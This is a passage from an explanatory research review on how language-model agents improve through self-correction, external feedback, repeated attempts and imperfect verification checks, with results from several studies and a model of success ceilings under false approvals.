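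A low *t* does less harm when *k* is high, and *k* may be high for strong models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, counted false rejections on 182 competition problems. With TextGrad, a method in which a model criticises the code, GPT-5.2 received misleading feedback on already correct code in 113 problems on average. Their own method runs several reference programs on many random inputs and uses their agreement to estimate which one to trust as a source of tests. It reduced the number to 14, but final accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 72.8%. GPT-5.2 probably kept most of the falsely rejected programs correct, although many of the revisions were unnecessary.

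### Why the rates change

For a single question, constant rates are a reasonable assumption if the agent sees only its last answer, because nothing else changes from turn to turn. Across many questions, however, the agent tends to repair its answers to the easy ones first, so the remaining wrong answers are increasingly on hard questions and the average repair rate falls. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B, but only over a few rounds.

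*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* provides evidence of this effect in newer models. It followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten attempts at repairing programs. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first programs for the same task had passed than if all had failed. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed, which alone would fit the two-rate model with R − C at about 0.47. The failures fit less well, because about 38% of the programs that never recovered remained the same wrong program for all ten attempts, so their repair rate was effectively zero regardless of the average on the first turn.

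How much revision improves accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of a DeepSeek model's. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek corrected 20% and hardly improved after the first round. The paper's error depth hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them concern how to set up the problem, and looking again does not reveal these.

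Other studies disagree about how long the gains last. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), most accuracy curves were flat after the first of five revisions. Flat curves are consistent with the two-rate model, which predicts them when R − C is small. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), by contrast, reports that small models kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds and made few correct answers wrong.

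Rates measured on one mixture of tasks may not apply to another. Reitich gave models arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, along with another model's worked solution, and used the measured rates to predict accuracy on new problems. For one pair of models, the average error was 0.8 percentage points when the mixture stayed the same. When all the problems came from a single level, the error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

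### When "right" and "wrong" are not enough

The two-rate model treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, tested a loop where this should have been a good approximation. They repeatedly asked a model to fix any bugs in 800 human-written C++ programs, some right and some wrong. The model saw only the current program, not test results or earlier versions.

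When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the whole file without random sampling, its rates depended on whether the loop began with a correct program. In loops that did, it fixed 4.0% of wrong programs per turn and broke 16.5% of correct ones. In loops that began with a wrong program, it fixed 10.1% and broke 7.3%. These rates imply that accuracy would approach about 20% and 58%, respectively, but the two-rate model allows only one limit. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model often has one preferred way to write a program. If so, it may change a human's correct version but leave its own alone.

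In some loops, the model never settled on a final program but kept adding and removing the same change. In some of these cycles, the program alternated between correct and incorrect. Cycles were more common when the model replaced one passage at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. Across both models and all settings, these partial edits also broke 19% to 44% of correct programs per turn, compared with 0.3% to 16.5% for whole-file rewrites.

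Discouraging revision altogether does not improve accuracy. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations that corresponded to its belief that code contained a bug. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction stopped the model from making edits. All correct programs stayed correct (R = 1) and all incorrect ones stayed incorrect (C = 0), so accuracy did not change.

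### Blind spots and long histories

Persistent errors in the check can change the result even if the average error rates are the same. If the better check accepts every wrong answer on one task in five and rejects every wrong answer on the others, *f* is still 0.2 for the first answers, and accuracy still rises from 50% to 60% after one revision. But accuracy then peaks at about 77% after nine revisions and slowly declines towards 70.6%, instead of rising towards 85.7%. On the tasks where the check accepts every wrong answer, the agent never corrects one. A chance false rejection can still lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one, which the check accepts from then on. The decline cannot be predicted from the error rates measured on the first turn.

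False rejections do more harm to the answers they affect when they persist. If a faulty test rejects a right answer every time, and the answer has a 60% chance of staying right through each revision (k = 0.6), the chance that it stays right through five revisions is 8%.

Models that check their own work may have blind spots. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output more often than the same kinds of error in outside text. Adding "Wait" after the error led to more corrections, which suggests that the models could correct such errors but did not do so without the prompt.

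Most agents see their earlier attempts as well as their last answer, but this history may not help them avoid repeating mistakes. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, models that received the full history recovered no more often than models that received only a critique, and on competition problems their recovery rate was 7.5 percentage points lower. With the full history, about 49% of the programs that never recovered stayed the same for ten attempts, compared with 38% with only a critique. Models may treat a wrong program in the conversation as an example to copy, much as they do when writing tests for their own code.

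Extra material can also reduce retention. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model. The programs and the instruction were the same in both cases, but R fell from 92% to 72%. The experiment covered only passing programs, so the extra material might still help with failing ones.

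### Conditions for steady learning

Under some conditions, an agent that uses its history well can keep improving instead of stalling at a limit like A\*. Xu and colleagues proved this for an agent that never sees its reward and learns only from language feedback. The agent considers many possible accounts of the task, such as different descriptions of what a user wants, and the true account must be among them. For each account, the agent must be able to judge how good any answer would be and how well a piece of feedback fits the account. The feedback must also be unbiased, in the sense described earlier.

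The HELiX algorithm discards hypotheses that fit the accumulated feedback poorly. If one answer is best under every remaining hypothesis, the agent gives that answer. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and gives the best answer under it. If that prediction is wrong, the feedback will usually help rule the hypothesis out.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over T turns compared with giving the best answer every time. Ignoring logarithmic factors in T, it grows no faster than

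T^(3/4) × √d × (log N)^(1/4),

where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different accounts and d measures how hard it is to learn the reward from the feedback. This d is the quantity that fell from 10,000 to 4 in the earlier example as the feedback became more detailed. Because regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per turn tends to zero. The improvement can be slow, since halving the bound on the average loss takes about 16 times as many turns. With a more regular measure of how well feedback fits an account, four times as many are enough.

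Random errors in the feedback do not prevent this, because they average out over the history. In the two-rate model, by contrast, they continue to reduce accuracy because the agent remembers only its last answer. Blind spots do not average out. If no test uses a list of even length, "return the upper middle number" fits the feedback exactly as well as the true definition of the median. More of the same feedback cannot distinguish the two, so d is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. A test that expects the wrong median is worse, because it makes a false account fit better than the true one.

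The proof applies to an ideal version of HELiX. Xu and colleagues tested a practical version, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a limited number of accounts and scored the possible moves under each. This agent earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than one that settled on a single account each turn. But in these games, every move reveals something true about the board. They also conjecture that the usual method of prompting a model with its history and taking its next answer has no such guarantee, because the agent may never try the answers that would correct its mistake.

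## Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again

In the median example, the agent added the missing sort after reading the test results. It might have added the sort without them, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An improvement after feedback can come from the feedback or from the extra attempt.

Extra attempts alone can produce large gains. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, and the loop ends at the first right answer, the agent solves a share

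1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of its tasks within k attempts. With p = 0.3, that is 30% on the first attempt and 66% within three. Suppose an agent that received a critique after each failure solved 75% within three attempts. Its accuracy would have risen by 45 percentage points, but the critiques would account for only 9 of them. Measuring the effect of feedback therefore requires a control, in which the agent makes the same number of attempts without it.

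### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some early gains from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, as in earlier experiments such as those by Shinn and colleagues, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the models decided for themselves whether to keep their answer.

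| Model and questions | First answer | After revision, stopping by ground truth | After two revisions, no ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If revision stops as soon as the answer matches the ground truth, the model keeps every right answer, so its accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing would raise accuracy under this rule. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, two more guesses would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the measured gain. These models are old, and some later ones improve when they revise without feedback, but the stopping rule has the same problem with any model.

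Huang and colleagues also objected to comparing methods that generate different numbers of answers. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems for two rounds, they produced nine answers per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Unequal instructions can also make a comparison misleading. On a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When the original prompt included the full instructions, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

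### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran a much larger comparison with the missing controls. Thirteen open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters each played both student and teacher, giving 169 pairs. The student attempted a problem. If the answer was wrong, the teacher wrote feedback without revealing the solution, and the student tried again, for up to ten attempts. The problems came from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (language puzzles) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles). Teachers had no reference answers, although on Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 they saw the answer-checking program's output.

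In the retry control, the student received its last attempt and an instruction to correct it. In the self-feedback condition, the same model also wrote the critique. The last condition used the teacher that produced the best result for each student. In a few cases, this teacher was another copy of the student. The table shows the share of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over students, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

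| Task set | Retry without feedback | Self-written feedback | Best teacher | Retry gain as a share of best-teacher gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) | 56% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 51% |
| Linguini | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) | 50% |

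Retrying alone produced about half the gain that students made with their best teacher. Self-written feedback added much less on average than feedback from a good teacher, and its effect varied widely between students. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen students scored lower with self-written feedback than with plain retrying, including GPT-OSS-120B (61.5% against 67.8%), while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9%.

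Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over all student-teacher pairs, students made 30.5% to 58.1% of their total gain on the first attempt with feedback and 70.8% to 86.8% by the fifth attempt, depending on the task set. This pattern alone does not show that the feedback worked, because students that retried without feedback would also tend to solve the easier problems first.

The choice of student mattered more than the choice of teacher. Differences between students explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained 1% to 13%. The same thirteen models filled both roles, so the students were not a more varied group. Even so, replacing a student's worst teacher with its best raised final accuracy by 9 to 16 points on average.

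Skill at solving problems also differs from skill at using feedback and from skill at teaching. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of the problems on the first attempt and 81% within ten attempts, while Gemma4-31B rose from 57.5% to 91%. In 30% to 41% of the comparisons between two teachers, the student did better with the one that solved fewer problems itself.

### What the student-teacher experiment isolates

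This experiment used ground truth to decide when each episode ended, as did the early work that Huang and colleagues criticised. Students never had to revise a right answer, and no wrong answer could end the loop. The experiment therefore measures how much a critique helps to repair wrong answers, but not the harm from false approvals and false rejections, which a complete proxy loop would include.

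The retry control also contains some feedback, because the student can infer from each request for another attempt that its last answer was wrong. Knowing this can help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let frontier models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points when the models saw their true scores and 9.3 when they saw no feedback. The gap between retrying and a good teacher therefore measures what an explanation adds to a reliable verdict, and the benefit of the verdict and explanation together is probably larger.

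Choosing the best teacher after seeing the results favours lucky teachers. If all thirteen were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would appear about 4 points better than average on the experiment's 512 Omni-MATH problems. This could explain only a small part of the 16.6-point lead over retrying. Gemma4-26B was also the best teacher on Omni-MATH for ten of the thirteen students, so choosing it in advance would have given nearly the same result.

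The ARC-AGI-1 figures are less reliable. Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry condition and 53.3% in the self-feedback condition, even though it had not yet received feedback in either. Excluding this model reduces the advantage of self-feedback over retrying from 8.7 points to about 5.

### Why good feedback goes unused

If students differ so much in what they gain, some must be failing to use feedback that is good enough. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with near-ideal critiques. GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and the worked solution if there was one, and explained the student's mistakes over up to ten attempts. A filter hid the final answer from the student. The students were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models.

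Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the students would have reached by making full use of the sound feedback. On competition mathematics, even the best students stayed 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues then had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 had not corrected. On four task sets, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude failing to apply clear and accurate feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The 100% figure is for competition mathematics and is based on very few errors, because that set has only 30 problems.

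The models also often kept returning to the same one or two options, although never repeating a rejected option would guarantee the right answer to any four-option question by the fourth attempt. Accuracy improved when the researchers drew 25 answers at a time and discarded those already rejected, but it still fell short of the ceiling. Neither a model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which errors would persist, and different models got stuck on different questions. All these models are now old, though Cupiał and colleagues found that much newer ones differ greatly in their use of feedback. Training can also improve a model's use of critiques.

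One likely cause is that the wrong answer stays in the conversation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it. On difficult problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%. GPT-5 lost about six percentage points on two of four competition sets and almost nothing on the others.

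Telling the models that the draft solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues measured how similar solutions were in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. Even after an explicit warning, the new solutions were closer to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. When Nemotron models recognised the error without being told, they recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined over repeated rounds of refinement, while a majority vote over independent answers kept improving.

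### Fresh attempts and placebo feedback

A model that can see its wrong answer may do worse than one that starts again, so retrying with that answer in view is a weak control for measuring the effect of feedback. A stricter control is a set of fresh attempts that uses the same amount of compute. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), fresh attempts beat self-repair in small code models, and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse when they received feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separated the effect of seeing the failed program from the effect of seeing its test results. Small models did better with both than with the program alone, but no better than with fresh attempts. The test results may have done little more than offset the harm from seeing the failed program.

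Another control is a placebo, which looks like feedback but lacks its specific content. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gave models that write software tests a placebo that kept the history and a rough indication of progress but left out the detailed results. Compared with the same number of fresh attempts, real feedback changed the share of held-out faults the tests caught by −6.1 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model and +2.7 for a Qwen3.5 model, while the placebo changed it by −6.2 and +3.2. The details made no measurable difference, although the researchers added this comparison after seeing their main results.

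Agents that repair whole software projects may not need much feedback from running code either. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), agents that could run little or no code fixed a comparable share of issues at much lower cost. Running code helped confirm correct ideas, but it also led to unproductive searches and steered some agents away from correct fixes.

Fresh attempts are a poor substitute for feedback when they are unlikely to include a right answer. The agent in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) wrote database queries, which have few correct forms. Using the correction budget for more samples instead lowered performance by 10% to 11%. Most of the benefit of correction came from noticing that a query had failed and trying again, while guidance based on the database's structure added only about one point.

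Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Review, Refine, Repeat*, tried to remove luck by having Gemini 1.5 models turn sketches into web pages with very little randomness in the output. Independent attempts stopped improving after two, but attempts that built on the best and worst pages so far kept improving. This shows that feedback can help without lucky variation. However, the comparison is unfair to independent attempts, which are nearly identical when there is so little randomness. With ordinary randomness, feedback's lead in layout score shrank from 3.3 points after two attempts to 1.0 after six.

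### Longer histories and better-informed teachers

The main student-teacher experiment kept only the latest turn in context. Cupiał and colleagues repeated it with the four Gemma 4 models and up to five earlier turns. The share of problems solved, averaged over attempts one to ten, rose by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, by contrast, the full history did not help. The results may differ because the teacher here also saw the longer history and could notice a repeated mistake. On Codeforces, the longer history added about 21 points when the teacher was the stronger programmer and 5 points otherwise, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

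Giving the teacher the right answer helped most where the teacher was otherwise unlikely to know it. With five turns of history, the share of Linguini puzzles solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Omni-MATH, the average over the ten attempts rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%, and a full worked solution was no better than the answer alone. On Codeforces, where the teacher already saw test results, a reference solution added less than one point. Some of these gains may come from teachers revealing the solution. A judge found that at most 5% of their messages did so, but a student that needs all ten attempts receives nine messages, so the share of conversations with a leak could be higher.

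Users can also know things that the agent does not. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without them. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. A judge model decided whether each issue was resolved, and on these conversations it agreed only slightly with a human (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On answers with deliberately inserted errors, where agreement was much better (0.81), the complaint raised Gemini's rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and Qwen's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

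Judges may also miss such improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real cases in which only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue, then asked a judge to choose the better revision or declare a tie. The judge chose the successful revision in only 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Researchers who relied on such a judge could conclude that useful feedback had no effect.

### Lessons kept for later tasks

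Feedback on one task can also improve an agent's work on the next. To study this, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built two streams of related tasks, 1,800 in AI research and 2,000 in office work. The agent attempted each task only once. After each attempt, a simulated user with a hidden rubric gave it a score and a written comment.

Tan and colleagues compared several ways of keeping the lessons, using a small model, Gemma4-E4B. EvoSkill writes the lessons as reusable instructions, and CASCADE stores successful cases as examples. REINFORCE++ updates the model's weights from the scores. Their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, also updates the weights, but first makes seven more attempts at each finished task in a copy of the task's files. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a rubric and grades these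 attempts.

| Method | Research: gain during the stream | Research: score on new tasks | Office: gain during the stream | Office: score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

The notes did little for this agent, and further tests suggest why. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, opened the stored instructions in fewer than 1% of cases, and its score did not change when the stronger GLM-5.2 wrote them. GLM-5.2 opened its own instructions 80% of the time, and its score rose from 81.1 without instructions to 87.5 with them. Opening the instructions is not enough, though, since Qwen still did much worse than GLM-5.2 when both received the same ones, partly because Qwen is the weaker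 model. CASCADE had a different problem in one case, where it retrieved an example about the right paper but the wrong kind of task, so the example did not mention the calculations that the agent needed to check.

About four-fifths of Self-Rewarded Exploration's gain on new research tasks came from repeated practice and self-grading, and the rest came from user feedback. The score rose from 21.3 to 37.4 when the rubric came from the task description alone, and to 41.2 with user feedback.

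Tan and colleagues also tested this method with poorer feedback, over 320 research tasks. With no feedback, the score on new tasks was 28.2. With scores but no comments it was 29.1, and with misleading comments on 80% of tasks it was 29.0. The differences between these three scores are too small to mean much. With normal feedback, the score had already reached 32.6 after 300 tasks, so most of the benefit of feedback seems to come from accurate comments. When half the feedback was missing, the score still stayed well above its starting value of 21.3.

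This resilience has limits. Only the comments in the feedback were misleading, and the scores remained correct. The model that wrote the rubric could also read the task and its files, which helped it keep track of the real requirements. In a separate check on 100 tasks, rubrics based on wrong comments ranked the attempts about as well as rubrics written without feedback. None of these tests covered false lessons in stored notes.

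### Learning how to reflect

If agents draw poor lessons from experience, better instructions for reflection may help. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for such instructions automatically. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash plays the same text game six times. After each game, GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites the agent's instructions for the next one. Another model then reviews the whole session and proposes a change to the prompt that tells GPT-5 how to reflect. The change stays if it improves learning across a set of validation tasks. After the search, the reflection prompt is fixed and the agent can use it on new tasks.

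The score is a weighted average over the six games, as a share of the maximum, with later games counting more. Extra games therefore don't raise the score unless the agent plays them better. On three games not used in the search, the agent scored 0.228 without learning, 0.286 with an ordinary reflection prompt and 0.414 with the learned one. The ordinary prompt ran on the same models in the same loop, so the difference comes from how GPT-5 reflected. The learned prompt also helped on unfamiliar customer-service tasks (0.583, against 0.433 with the ordinary prompt) and slightly on unfamiliar websites (0.766 against 0.722).

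An agent that reflects poorly can do worse than one that does not reflect at all. On the three games used in the search, Reflexion, the 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, scored 0.173, while an agent that learned nothing scored 0.195. To guard against bad lessons, the learned prompts instruct GPT-5 to work out whether a failure came from wrong advice or from advice the agent ignored, to record the conditions under which a finding held, and to keep the best verified approach while testing small changes. However, Lou and colleagues measured success in the games by the game's own score, so these results do not show whether such precautions would work when the feedback is wrong.

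## Choosing when to stop and which answer to submit

An agent that keeps trying will often produce a right answer, but it can submit only one and must choose it using an imperfect check. In the median example, the loop stopped at the second attempt because the tests accepted it, though a third attempt might have handled lists of even length.

### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task, each from scratch, and submits the first one that the check accepts. Each attempt is right with probability p. The check accepts a given attempt with probability

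s = *t*p + *f*(1 − p),

where *t*p is the chance that the attempt is right and passes, and *f*(1 − p) is the chance that it is wrong and passes. The check rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. Otherwise the agent has an answer to submit, which is right with probability *t*p / s, whichever attempt it came from. The chance of submitting a right answer within N attempts is therefore

S(N) = [*t*p / (*t*p + *f*(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

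Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the agent makes all N attempts and then picks at random among the accepted ones. As N grows, the bracket containing N approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches the share of accepted answers that are right, and cannot exceed it. The table uses a check with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1.

| Attempts | p = 0.3: produces a right answer | p = 0.3: submits one | p = 0.05: produces a right answer | p = 0.05: submits one |
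|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 40% | 25% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.4% | 100% | 32.1% |

On the harder task, about two out of three submitted answers are wrong if the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something.

False rejections mostly add time, while false approvals reduce accuracy. The ceiling depends on the check only through the ratio of *f* to *t*, so a check with *t* = 0.45 and *f* = 0.05 has the same ceiling as the one in the table. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that an agent following this rule needs 1/s attempts on average. At p = 0.3, that is 2.9 attempts with the check in the table and 5.9 with the stricter one. They also find that the ceiling exceeds the accuracy of a single unchecked attempt by p(1 − p)(*t* − *f*) / s, which at p = 0.3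 is 49 percentage points for both checks. A check that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, has a ceiling of 100%.

The ceiling hardly matters when there are few attempts. At p = 0.3, false approvals lower the success rate by 1.9 percentage points after two attempts and 17.5 points after ten, compared with a check that has the same *t* and no false approvals.

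The formula applies to a single task, and averaging p over tasks before using it can greatly overstate how many tasks get solved. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3 8B's attempts are right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce a right answer to 96% of them. Ten attempts actually produce a right answer to only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in Iyengar's data.

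### Weaker models and costly mistakes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already described this limit in full in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests. They used enlarged versions of these test suites as a stand-in for ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Some models' passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Such a model cannot catch up by making more attempts, because they do not change how often a passing program is right.

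The ceiling formula explains much of this, since a lower p means a lower ceiling with the same check. Iyengar found that *f* on HumanEval rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because *f* is the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs can pass more often and still make up a smaller share of its passing programs, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time with *f* = 0.31, and a weak one is right 10% of the time with *f* = 0.015. If every right program passes, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, against about 12% of the weak model's.

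An error rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another. When the check gives a score, adjusting the pass mark for each model can help. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar instead set a separate pass mark for each version, so that 90% of that version's right answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would produce.

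Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a false approval does damage, such as when faulty code is put into use. They gave one point for submitting a correct program, deducted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though extra attempts themselves lost no points. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

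On a single task with a fixed p, every attempt has the same odds of producing a right submission rather than a wrong one, so if the first attempt is worth making, all the others are too. Across tasks, however, the best number of attempts is small because difficulty varies. The agent soon finishes the easy tasks, leaving mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with two kinds of task and values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The model solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones per attempt, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.25. The table is calculated from these values, and each row assumes that the check rejected all earlier attempts.

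| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Right submissions for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |

An attempt is worth making as long as the value in the last column exceeds the penalty. The agent should therefore make one attempt if the penalty is two points and none if it is six.

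At low penalties, the best number of attempts was much larger for the Code Llama and Command models because their share of false approvals rose more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. The experiments used old models and assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program, which is unrealistic for tests that an agent writes itself.

### Voting and extra judges

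An agent that has no way to check its answers can sample several and submit the most common one. Iyengar found that the accuracy of this majority vote stayed near 43% on MATH with Llama 3 8B, although at least one sample was right for 98% of the problems. If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

Asking several judges has a similar weakness. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. In a third of cases, at least six of the eight judges accepted the wrong answer. On such answers, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge chosen at random.

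Whether extra judge calls help depends on how they change both error rates. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the probabilities that a majority of k calls accepts a right answer and a wrong one. Because the ceiling depends only on the ratio of false to true acceptance, k calls lower the ceiling for a task exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

A vote that accepts more wrong answers than a single call does lowers the ceiling only if it increases their acceptance by a larger factor than it increases acceptance of right answers. Suppose 60% of wrong answers pass each call with probability 0.75, and the rest pass with probability 0.05. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority of very many calls accepts 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of right answers, voting does not change *t*, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each call accepts any right answer with probability 0.6, a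 majority of very many calls accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar's data contain both patterns. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right answers by 1.026. This meets the condition, but success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased acceptance of right ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

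### Planning from a small labelled sample

SPLIT, Iyengar's method for dividing a budget between attempts and checking, starts with a pilot. The developer takes a set of tasks with known answers, has the model make perhaps 32 attempts at each, and records which attempts were right and which the check accepted.

SPLIT uses these records to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the check is wrong, and whether different models fail on the same tasks. It combines each task's count with the pattern across the other tasks, because a model that failed all 32 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of 1% or 2%. It then applies the success formula to every plan within the developer's budget and picks the one with the highest predicted success. A plan specifies which models to use, how many attempts to make, and how many judge calls to make per attempt or what pass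 mark to use.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each dataset and tested the chosen plans on the other half. In every setting, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not cover even one attempt by Llama 3 70B. Using the whole budget for attempts, with one judge call each, was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

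The right pass mark also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that made one attempt per issue solved 32.5% of issues without a check. Requiring a score of 0.5 from a model that rated the fixes cut this to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no other attempt to use. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

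Choosing among these plans does not require accurate forecasts. If SPLIT overestimates every plan by ten points, it still picks the best one. On MATH with a simulated check, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but its chosen plans lost only 0.54 points. Assuming that models and judge calls fail independently is more harmful because it distorts the comparison between plans. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on MATH, the predicted gain from using both models was 5 points under that assumption and 2.4 with SPLIT, while the actual gain was 1.6.

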